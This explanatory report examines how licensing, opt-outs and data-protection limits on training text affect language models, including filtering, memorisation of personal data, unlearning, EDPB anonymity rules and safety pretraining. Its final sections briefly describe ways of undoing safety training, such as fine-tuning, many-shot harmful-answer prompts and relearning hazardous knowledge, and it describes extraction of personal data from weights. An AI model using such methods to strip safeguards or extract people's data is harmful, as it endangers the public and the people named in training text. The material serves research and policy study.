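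To test their corpus, the Common Pile team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They report that the models perform about as well as Meta's first two 7B Llama models, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power. The Llama models date from 2023, two years before Comma. In a controlled comparison, the Common Pile also produced much better models than the other three corpora, which shows that the choice of sources makes a big difference even under strict licensing rules.

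The amount of text is a harder limit. English text takes up very roughly four bytes per token, so 7.6 terabytes is a little under 2 trillion tokens before any cleaning. The larger Comma model must have trained on some of it more than once, while Apertus had several times as much text available. The corpus is also unusually rich in patents, court rulings and, because of copyright terms, American books from before 1929. It has far less recent journalism, fiction and personal writing, so a model trained on it would most likely fall behind in those areas.

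### Licensed text still names people

An open licence covers only copyright. The author or publisher who grants it can't waive the data protection rights of the people in the text. If the local newspaper published its article under an open licence, the Common Pile could include it, along with Ingrid Maas's age and street. A developer covered by the GDPR would still need a legal ground for using those details.

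Some openly licensed sources contain a lot of personal data. Court decisions describe people's divorces, debts and alleged crimes. The Common Pile also includes public chat logs from users of Ubuntu, a free operating system, going back to 2004, and comments by programmers on GitHub. Many of these people probably never expected a company to train a model on what they wrote. A corpus of openly licensed text can therefore be safer than Apertus's under copyright law but no safer under data protection law.

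### Why the scores don't isolate the data

None of these comparisons measures how much the legal limits reduce performance, because the models differ in too many other ways. For example, Apertus uses a more efficient training method. When the team trained a 7B model on the same data as OLMo 2, the method reached the same training loss (a measure of prediction error) with 30% fewer tokens. If an Apertus model ties with an OLMo model on a benchmark, the better method may be making up for performance lost by excluding websites.

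Other differences also work against Apertus. The developers devoted about 40% of the original training data to languages other than English, which left less room for the English text that helps on English tests. They also think the 70B model's learning rate was too low, which could explain part of its disappointing scores. They attribute some of version 1.0's weakness in mathematics and coding to the fact that most competitors had received extra reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones.

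Comma's results have the same problem. Its developers trained it with as much computing power as the older Llama models used, but they also benefited from two more years of research on filtering and training.

Like the filter in Fan and colleagues' experiment, the Apertus pipeline doesn't target patient forums or children's message boards, so Apertus's scores don't measure how much performance a model would lose if its developers followed the EDPB's draft in full.

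### Licences, users' data and search

Developers can buy licences to recover some of the text they exclude. The best evidence that this helps is the Norwegian experiment with publishers' books and newspapers. Licences are most useful for text that has few substitutes. Apertus's developers have bought no licences.

Platforms can train on their own users' posts and conversations. Meta argued for this but offered no measurements. A university project without a social network does not have this option, and the Swiss National AI Institute declares that it trained on no user data.

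A chatbot can also search for a page when someone asks a question. This works for isolated and recent facts, as chatbots showed when they repeated details from two-month-old websites about invented people. Search helps less with skills that a model has to learn from many examples, such as writing in the Groningen dialect.

Search also avoids some of the objections to training. For example, a chatbot could still look up a shop's prices under Shoptet's default line. The result is less satisfactory for Ingrid Maas, because a chatbot could find the article online and repeat her age even if the developer had removed it from its corpus.

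### When synthetic text brings excluded knowledge back

Apertus's developers use synthetic text more than any other substitute. They trained version 1.5 on a small amount of it alongside ordinary web pages, and on much more when they turned the model into an assistant.

For mathematics, the team had an early version of the 8B model attempt each problem eight times. If it never found the right answer, they added a worked solution from a stronger model and checked that the final answer was correct. About 88% of the 400,000 problems they tested from one large collection needed such a solution. Some solutions came from existing datasets, and the team generated others with open-weight models, including Kimi, Qwen, Gemma and MiniMax.

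The team trained otherwise identical models with and without these worked solutions. When the models reasoned before answering, the solutions raised mathematics test scores by 7 to 18 points. They also lowered scores on instruction-following tests by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the models' reasoning repeated endlessly.

Although Apertus was built on permitted data, the synthetic text used to train it may pass on some of what stronger models learned from sites that had opted out. The developers of those models usually don't disclose their training text, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from such sites.

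How much excluded material reaches the new model through generated text depends on the task. If a developer asks an unrestricted model to write a thousand questions and answers about rare diseases, the model has to draw on what it learned in training, possibly from the medical sites that the developer excluded. If the developer supplies a permitted page and asks for a translation or a simpler version, most of the content comes from that page, although the model may add facts of its own. A checked solution to an equation mainly teaches a method and is unlikely to contain personal data such as an address.

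Synthetic text can include unwanted material from the model that wrote it or from that model's instructions. In one dataset, the Apertus team found answers that named the model that wrote them, EuroLLM, and had other models rewrite them. A set of image captions included pieces of the instructions given to the model that wrote them, and Apertus sometimes reproduced those pieces. In the same way, synthetic text could include details about private people that the model that wrote it had memorised.

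Developers can avoid the problem by using a teacher model trained within the limits. According to a model description hosted by FriendliAI, the team made smaller Apertus models by training them to imitate Apertus 8B on 1.7 trillion tokens from the original pipeline, without adding new data sources. These models can gain only what Apertus had already learned from permitted pages, so the method makes a model smaller and cheaper but doesn't recover any excluded knowledge.

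The Common Pile excludes text written by language models for copyright reasons, because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. A developer who followed this rule could not use the model-written worked solutions that improved Apertus's mathematics.

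## What removing personal details does, before and after training

Excluding a website removes everything on it, useful or not. A developer that wants to keep the advice on foot rot in the newspaper article about Ingrid Maas can instead delete or disguise the details about her and train on the rest. If she objects only after training, the developer has to change the finished model or control its answers, and both are much harder.

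### One paragraph before and after filtering

Suppose the article includes this paragraph:

> Ingrid Maas, 66, closes her veterinary practice in Lindeveen on Friday. Pieter Bos takes over her patients (058 055 5012, p.bos@dierenarts.example). Maas always advised farmers to treat foot rot by standing their sheep in a zinc sulphate footbath.

A pattern filter replaces the email address and phone number with the words EMAIL and PHONE, but leaves the names, age, jobs and village unchanged.

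To pseudonymise text, a developer uses software to label the words that refer to people and places, then replaces them with placeholders such as PERSON1 or with invented names. The table shows what a model could still learn if the developer does this after running the pattern filter.

| What the paragraph could teach | Pattern filter only | Placeholders for people and places | Fake names, real village |
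|---|---|---|---|
| How to reach Pieter Bos | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Ingrid Maas is 66 and has retired | Kept | Now about PERSON1 | Now about "Anna de Wit" |
| The vet in Lindeveen is 66 and has retired | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Zinc sulphate footbaths are a treatment for foot rot | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Placeholders protect Maas best here. If a fake name replaces hers, anyone who knows that Lindeveen has only one vet can still identify her. The text may also make a false statement about somebody else, since there could be a real vet called Anna de Wit.

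Some developers still prefer fake names because the text reads normally. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for preparing training data, argues that placeholders damage a document's structure and make it harder to generate good questions and answers from it. The toolkit uses the same fake name throughout one sample and a new one in the next, so that nobody can link the samples. This works for a private person, but a prime minister would have a different name in every article, and a model could not learn much about her career.

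Models trained on ordinary names perform worse when placeholders replace those names. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), replacing names in the test material with placeholders lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-72B by 6.9 points and that of the weaker Teuken-7B by 2.3. The models encountered placeholders only after training, so the result doesn't show how training on them affects a model.

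### What pattern filters find

Pattern filters work well on email addresses. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus that its developers had already filtered. The paper found placeholders in 3.74% of sampled documents and a surviving email address in only 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

Phone numbers are much harder to identify than email addresses, because many other numbers look like them. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote improved filters for the Pile, an older corpus of 383 billion tokens, and checked a sample of the matches by hand. They estimate that 77% of the email matches were real addresses, but only 22% of the matches for ordinary US and Canadian phone numbers were real phone numbers. One false match was 2147483647, the largest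 whole number that many programs can store, which begins with a Dallas area code. A developer who masked every phone number match would replace nearly a million strings that were not phone numbers.

These percentages measure the share of matches that were correct, not the share of identifiers the filters missed. Detectors that use a language model do slightly better, but Subramani and colleagues consider them far too slow for a whole pretraining corpus. This helps explain why developers of large corpora usually mask a few formats and leave names unmasked, as EPFL and its partners did for Apertus.

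### What remains after cleaning

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much personal data can survive attempts to remove it. The paper audits a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from Common Crawl's archives. CommonPool's curators had filtered out sexual content and released the dataset with a tool that blurs faces.

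They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They also searched for résumés, threw out templates and obvious fakes, and tried to match the remaining 805 to real people. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news story that matched the résumé on at least three details, such as a job title and a university. From this they estimated that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 résumés of people with a public online presence. Some of the résumés also contained other people's details, including referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth.

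CommonPool's face-blurring tool missed faces in an estimated 100 million or more images. In tests by the dataset's curators, models trained with and without blurring performed about equally well. That result would make it hard for a European developer to argue that it needed the unblurred faces.

The captions and the text inside the images are closer to what a language model trains on. In the sample, Hong and colleagues found full names linked to a sexual orientation in 22 cases, a religion in 42 and a race or ethnicity in 81. Many came from news articles, including one about a high school student at a queer event. The student had probably agreed to appear in that article, but not in a training dataset. These details are special-category data, and they have no fixed format that a pattern filter could match.

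### How often models repeat identifiers

A model does not always reproduce the personal data in its training corpus. To measure how often models do, Subramani and colleagues took 483 identifiers from the Pile that they had checked by hand. They gave the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of text preceding each identifier and looked at the most probable continuation.

The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly, and the one with 160 million reproduced 2.7%. The larger model repeated almost 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. Some of the email addresses may have been guesses, since a model can often predict an address from a name and employer mentioned just before it.

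Someone who has the preceding 80 tokens often has the whole page. The leak matters more if the page has gone offline or a shorter prompt is enough. With only ten tokens of context, the largest model still got about a third of the characters right on average.

Pythia dates from 2023, and developers who now mask email addresses should get much lower figures for them. The Pythia figures are better evidence of what can happen without a filter than of what today's chatbots reveal.

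### How deleting one person's data can expose another's

Filtering before training covers everyone whose details match a pattern, whereas people object individually. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that honouring these objections can have a strange side effect.

The researchers inserted real email addresses into encyclopaedia text and used it to further train GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The addresses came from the published emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and each appeared exactly once. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and collected every inserted address it produced.

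The researchers then removed those addresses from the data and trained the original model again. This time it produced addresses it had not revealed before. They removed these too, and it took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also made the model produce new ones.

Retraining always involves some chance, so the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data. These produced fewer distinct addresses than the models trained after a removal. The addresses that appeared later were ones the first model could already predict fairly well, so it had been close to producing them from the start. If a developer deleted Ingrid Maas's address and retrained, the new model might start producing Pieter Bos's.

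Deletion can still be useful. In another experiment, the team trained ten models on growing numbers of addresses. The model trained on all of them revealed 283, while the model trained on half revealed 57. Adding addresses also put the existing ones at greater risk. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the ones both models had trained on.

Together, the two experiments support removing everyone's identifiers before training rather than waiting for individuals to complain. Subramani and colleagues cite this work in support of better filtering. The work covers only email addresses and additional training on a small dataset, so the size of the effect in a large model's pretraining is uncertain.

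### Why removing duplicates helps

If a dozen sister sites carry the article about Ingrid Maas, the model trains on her age and street a dozen times. Each copy adjusts the weights to make the same words more likely. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that duplication strongly increases memorisation.

Their own results show the limits of deduplication. Every address in their data appeared only once, and the models still produced some of them. A model might train on the address of a John McCarthy without being able to produce it, then become able to after training on other text containing "John" or "McCarthy". The researchers found 177 addresses that models produced only after this kind of later training. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, the models produced only 10 of them.

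A developer can delete eleven copies of an article, but not every page that mentions somebody called John. Standard deduplication also misses mass-produced text with varied wording, because it looks for nearly identical pages. In the Slovak corpus, Šuppa and colleagues found a farm of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, 5.3% of the total, that the duplicate detector had not flagged. If a farm like that rewrote the story about the vet a hundred times, most of the versions might stay in the training data.

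### What a model loses when names disappear

Masking names protects private people, but it can also leave a model without information about public ones. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced almost all names before pretraining, including the names of places and organisations. They trained pairs of small models on the same English text, keeping the real names for one model in each pair and using placeholders for the other. Placeholder numbers applied only within a document, so a model could not connect two articles about the same person.

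The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Test | Real names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts from memory (LAMA) | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| Encyclopaedia questions from memory (SQuAD) | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| Simple facts, with a relevant text supplied | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| Encyclopaedia questions, with the text supplied | 49.8 | 56.7 |
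| Practical physical tasks (PIQA) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

The model trained with placeholders learned almost nothing about named people and places, but it was better at using a text it was given. That could be a good tradeoff for a chatbot that always looks things up.

Recall collapsed partly because the researchers' procedure also puts placeholders into the questions, and a question such as "Where was PERSON1 born?" can't be answered. The researchers also trained both models on practice questions for each test, so the scores don't show how the models would do without that practice.

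Even with this thorough masking, the software missed 10% to 13% of the names. Descriptions can also identify people without naming them. The researchers give the example of the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, who was born in an island state. A description like "the retired vet from Lindeveen" can identify someone in the same way.

Data protection law would not require a developer to go this far, because it doesn't protect the names of rivers, companies or people who died long ago. The experiment therefore shows the most a model could lose from masking. A more realistic filter would mask private individuals and leave public figures. A developer could exempt the names on a ready-made list like the one Hong and colleagues used, which covers about 48,000 living people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages.

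That would keep heads of state and film stars in the corpus but remove a mayor of Lindeveen. It would also keep a private person who shares a name with a footballer. Public figures have data protection rights too, although the EDPB accepts that being a public figure can affect what a person should reasonably expect. None of the experiments here tested such a filter, so the loss in model performance from masking only private people is unknown.

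### When filters remove whole topics

Filters for sensitive subjects can do more damage than filters for identifiers, because they usually delete the whole page. The best-known example is C4, a corpus Google released in 2019. Its developers removed every page that contained any word on a list of obscene and sexual terms.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues later examined the deleted pages. They grouped a sample by topic and found that only about 31% fell into mainly sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science and law. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, even though many of those pages were neither sexual nor offensive.

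Filtering pages by how many listed words they contain works better than deleting every page that contains one. In the Slovak corpus, 0.39% of documents contain three or more words from a profanity list. Šuppa and colleagues tested three rules for finding adult spam, all of which select pages from that group. A native speaker judged 46 of the 51 labelled pages to be junk or not Slovak. That is encouraging, but these labels are little help in judging pages with only one or two listed words, which may include pages on sexual health or reports of rape trials. The researchers also did not train a model to test whether removing the spam made a difference.

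Many developers now use classifiers, which assess the text as a whole. EPFL and its partners trained theirs for Apertus on examples of violence and of bias over race, gender, religion and disability. Such a classifier can recognise abuse that contains no swear words. It could also wrongly flag a woman's account of the racist abuse she received, particularly if the developer removes a fixed share of documents in each language, as Apertus's developers did.

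A filter for special-category data would have similar problems. Hong and colleagues had to check their matches by hand because words like "African" and "Indian" often describe a region rather than a person's ethnicity. A developer who deleted every page with such words would lose a lot of text about geography and history.

The law gives no reason to do that. A page explaining how insulin works contains no personal data unless it also describes an identifiable person. It is better to remove the link between a person and a condition, such as the baker's remark about her brother's diabetes. The EDPB does suggest leaving out publications that could expose particular people or groups to abuse, prejudice or physical harm. Applied narrowly, this might exclude a site that outs gay teenagers, but a broad application could also exclude much of what gay people write about their own lives.

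### Objections that arrive after training

If Ingrid Maas objects after the model is trained, the developer can train a new model without the article, try to remove the article's influence from the existing model, or block her details from appearing in the model's answers.

Retraining is the most reliable of these. Borkar and colleagues call it the current gold standard but say it may not always be practical. A developer will not repeat a training run that cost millions because one retired vet objected, so it would normally collect objections and deal with them in the next version. The new model can still learn about her from any page the developer failed to find.

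Unlearning means adjusting the weights of a trained model so that it stops producing certain information but otherwise works as before. One method is to train the model briefly in the opposite direction, making the unwanted text less probable. It is hard to tell whether the information has been removed from the model or the model has only stopped producing it.

The evidence points towards the second explanation. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used existing unlearning methods on sets of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models also recovered other facts from the same sets, which were not in the retraining data and could not be guessed from it. For knowledge from pretraining, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

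Facts can also return without anyone trying to recover them. Developers often compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, so they run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, which rose to 83% after heavy compression. The compression apparently erased the small changes that unlearning had made to the weights.

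Borkar and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary training. Their models stopped producing some email addresses as training went on, then started again when later training text overlapped with them. Nobody had tried to remove those addresses from the models, but the result is another reason not to assume that information is gone because a model has stopped producing it.

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, without changing the model. It can take effect within hours of a complaint. But names are as hard to block as they are to search for in a corpus. Blocking "Ingrid Maas" also stops the chatbot from discussing other women with that name, and the chatbot may still answer a question about who used to treat the sheep in Lindeveen.

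| Remedy | What the model still knows | What the chatbot will say | How the detail can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the pages | Nothing from those pages | The detail, if another source supplies it | Missed copies or a web search |
| Unlearning | Often much of it | Usually nothing in reply to a simple question | Further training or compression |
| Output filter | Everything it knew before | Nothing that the filter recognises | A rephrased question, or use of the weights without the filter |

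The last risk is decisive for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot make users run its filter.

In its draft guidelines, the EDPB relies on output filters for special-category data for now. It treats unlearning as a longer-term option that could replace filters or retraining if it can ever guarantee deletion. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB also suggested letting people report what a model had revealed about them and how they got it to. Maas could send in the question that produced her age, and the developer could use it to test whether a remedy had worked.

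### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so if a developer can show that its model is anonymous, people can no longer demand that the developer delete their data from the weights.

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous, even though its weights are only numbers. The model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from it, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, and to all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

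Some models cannot count as anonymous because they are designed to reproduce personal data, such as a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice. Authorities judge other models case by case, considering how much time and money it would take to extract personal data, what technology is available and who can use the model. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one on the open internet.

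The developer has to supply the evidence. It can point to the sources it left out, the personal data it filtered and the way it trained the model. The EDPB mentions differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the weights. Output filters help less because they don't stop someone who has the weights from extracting personal data, though they can make it harder to obtain by questioning the model.

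The developer should also attack its own model, for example by trying to extract training text or to determine whether a particular document was in the corpus. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If the documentation does not show that the safeguards work, an authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

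A model that repeats one email address in five, as the largest Pythia models did, would have little chance of meeting this demanding standard. Borkar and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text can make a model reveal personal details it had not revealed before, so even a model that passes every test at release may later fall short. Anyone can train a downloadable model further, so an authority could well count further training among the means people are likely to use.

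### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

If an authority finds that a developer had no legal ground for training on posts from a patient forum, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the posts. If erasing only part of the dataset is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase all of it, or even the model, provided this is proportionate. It can consider how serious the breach was, what a remedy would cost and whether retraining would correct the breach. National law may add restrictions. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of unlawfully processed data.

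A fine removes nothing from the model, and erasing the dataset affects only later models. The developer has to erase or retrain the current model to remove what it learned from the posts.

Whether anyone may keep using the model depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios.

In the first case, the model retains personal data and the same developer runs it as a chatbot. The original breach does not automatically make the chatbot unlawful. But if the authority orders the developer to delete the patients' data, the developer can't keep processing it in the chatbot. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the service, the breach also counts in the new balancing test, partly because patients would not expect their posts to end up in a chatbot.

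In the second scenario, another organisation, such as a hospital, acquires the model with the personal data still in it. The hospital is responsible for its own use of the model and must check appropriately that the developer trained it lawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. The check should be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is greater. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law. An authority can take that declaration into account, but the declaration isn't conclusive.

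In the third case, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The GDPR still covers any personal data that users type into the chatbot, and the authority can still punish the developer for the original training. The developer's word is not enough to establish that the model is anonymous.

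The third scenario allows a developer to keep general knowledge that it obtained unlawfully. The model could still explain how people live with Parkinson's disease, as long as nobody could extract a patient's details from it. The developer would have to show this for every patient on the forum, including those whose details become extractable only after another patient's are removed.

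## How the choice of sources shapes model behaviour

A model trained without posts from patient forums would have less information about living with Parkinson's disease. It might also respond differently to a frightened patient, because those posts show how people talk to each other about illness.

Researchers have hardly tested how legal exclusions change a model's behaviour. The best evidence comes from experiments that filtered training text for other reasons, mostly to reduce abuse or to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. They show how changing the sources affects behaviour, but the text they removed differs from what data protection law would exclude.

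Commercial models provide little evidence of how the choice of sources shapes behaviour, because their developers apply several filters at once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details, followed by safety training. If such a model behaves well, outsiders can't tell which of these steps was responsible.

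### Filtering out abuse

An early study by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The researchers used a classifier to score how likely readers were to find each page in C4 profane, insulting or threatening. They then removed every page above a chosen score and trained a model on the rest.

The table shows the percentage change compared with a model trained on all of C4. The researchers measured how well each model recognised toxicity after extra training on labelled examples.

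| Pages removed from C4 | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 5% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic 14% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic 24% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic 39% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic 8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter for toxic pages halved the model's toxic output but made it worse at recognising abuse, which matters to anyone using the model to moderate a website's comments. Removing the least toxic pages instead increased toxic output and made the model better at recognising abuse.

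The lower scores on ordinary questions may be partly due to training on less text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a different filter raised those scores by 2.5% even though it removed the 9% of C4 that looked least like Wikipedia and books. That filter also made the output 7.3% more toxic. Well-written text isn't necessarily polite, and books in particular contain a lot of swearing and sex.

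The researchers also tested the word list that C4's developers originally used. It removed 21% of the pages and reduced toxic output by 26%. The classifier achieved a slightly smaller reduction by removing only 14%, so the crude word list discarded more text for a similar benefit.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports experiments on small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences clearly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic content itself contributed to the bias. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences avoided the loss in performance, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced biases of its own.

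A toxicity filter can also remove personal data by accident. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in the Pile were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as average to contain various kinds of personal details. They found no such pattern in C4, where pages rated as high quality contained more names but fewer email addresses and phone numbers. Developers therefore can't rely on toxicity or quality filters to remove personal data.

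### Removing whole kinds of source

In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine kinds of source and trained models that each left out one kind. The table gives the results for six of these models, as percentage changes from a model trained on the whole Pile.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | All questions | Biomedical questions | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
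| Chat logs, emails, subtitles and similar text | 1% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +0.2% | +4.2% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | 0.0% | −6.2% |
| Web pages that Reddit users recommended | 7% | −1.4% | −1.0% | −5.2% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% | −5.8% | −0.2% |
| Common Crawl pages | 27% | −4.8% | −4.6% | −2.1% |

Removing a larger source of text doesn't necessarily hurt a model more. The Pile contained less than half as much text from books as from biomedical papers, but removing the books lowered the average score more than twice as much as removing the papers did. Removing ordinary web pages hurt biomedical answers almost as much as removing the biomedical papers, presumably because so many web pages discuss health.

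The first row is weak evidence that a developer can do without social media. The group in that row includes European Parliament debates, film subtitles and technical support chats, which have little in common with Facebook posts. The group was also tiny, and the researchers trained only one model for each row, so differences of a few tenths of a percent are not meaningful.

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), researchers gave existing models further training on Twitter/X posts, using engagement figures to separate out viral junk. Models trained on the junk began to skip steps in their reasoning. A developer who excludes a social network may therefore benefit from losing some of its most popular posts. The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary conversations, such as those in the Groningen dialect, and it tested adding posts to a finished model rather than leaving them out from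 the start.

The main worry with news is political slant. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes further training of RoBERTa, an older language model, on left-leaning and right-leaning news and Reddit posts. Most versions moved further from the political centre when the text dated from after Donald Trump's rise to power rather than before. Because neutral outlets block AI crawlers more often than partisan ones, honouring opt-outs could also push a model away from the centre. The effect would probably be much weaker, since news is a small part of a web corpus and RoBERTa's extra training text was chosen to be partisan.

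Opt-outs may also make the news in a corpus older. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year between the training text and the test lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter models' scores by about 0.4 points on average, and by 0.6 to 0.7 points on the two news tasks. Further training on examples from the same year as the test did not remove the difference. Models with 20 million parameters showed almost no effect, so an ageing corpus may affect larger models more. Opt-outs may have a smaller effect than the study found, because they remove recent pages only from some sites, while the older versions of C4 lacked all recent pages.

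### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot to behave as an assistant before they release it, and this training can correct bad behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that has learned from toxic text is easier to correct.

In one experiment, researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total, while the amount of C4 text stayed the same.

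The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan posts and with 10% 4chan posts, the share that gave the best results after steering. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
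|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model with 4chan posts was more toxic. After every kind of correction, it was less toxic than the other model.

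Li and colleagues think this is because a model that rarely encounters toxic text doesn't learn to represent toxicity distinctly. Its internal pattern for toxicity overlaps with those for other concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disrupts unrelated abilities. With more examples, the pattern becomes easier to isolate. Consistent with this, they found that a simple classifier detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts than from that of a model trained without them.

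The advantage is smaller than it looks in the last row, because strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general predictions more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one. Compared at those settings, the 4chan model scored far better on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again. The best share for a large model could be quite different, and a developer whose corpus already contains plenty of abuse might gain nothing by adding more.

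### Teaching a model about harmful text

Developers can also keep the subject matter of harmful pages while changing how the pages present it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and compared several ways of handling the more harmful ones.

All the models received the same kind of safety training afterwards, and almost all harmful requests then failed. The differences appeared only after the researchers gave the models some further training on school maths problems, which often weakens safety training even though the problems are harmless. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

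- 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered pages
- 43.8% for the model trained only on pages rated 0
- 33.6% with harmful pages rewritten to explain their context
- 25.1% with added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests
- 20.0% with added lessons about why such requests are harmful

The last three steps build on each other. In one rewritten page, a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

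Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never exposed to unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Most of the improvement came from text the researchers had generated, so the results are stronger evidence for teaching models how to respond than for leaving harmful pages unchanged. The results don't show how much the 5-point rise for the model trained only on safe pages would vary between training runs.

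Later work supports part of this. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that safety material helps most in normal use if developers start adding it at the beginning of pretraining or after the first fifth. But when another team used training to try to undo the safeguards in Maini and colleagues' filtered models, some versions resisted no better than unfiltered ones. A prompt containing several examples of harmful answers could also get them to comply with harmful requests.

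### Removing hazardous biology

Removal worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which targeted knowledge instead of manners. The team tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from relevant scientific papers, which eliminated 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They repeated some of the remaining text to replace the lost tokens.

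The filtered models did no better than chance on open-ended questions about the hazardous topics, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, the filtered models were more resistant to relearning it than models with other safeguards, whose safeguards usually fail within a few hundred training steps.

The effect was large because, as in Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment, the filter removed nearly everything on one subject. Website opt-outs, by contrast, usually leave other pages about the subject available.

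Removing a topic from the training data can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study could answer questions about hazardous biology well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Web search can therefore supply the information that filtering removed, as it can with personal data.

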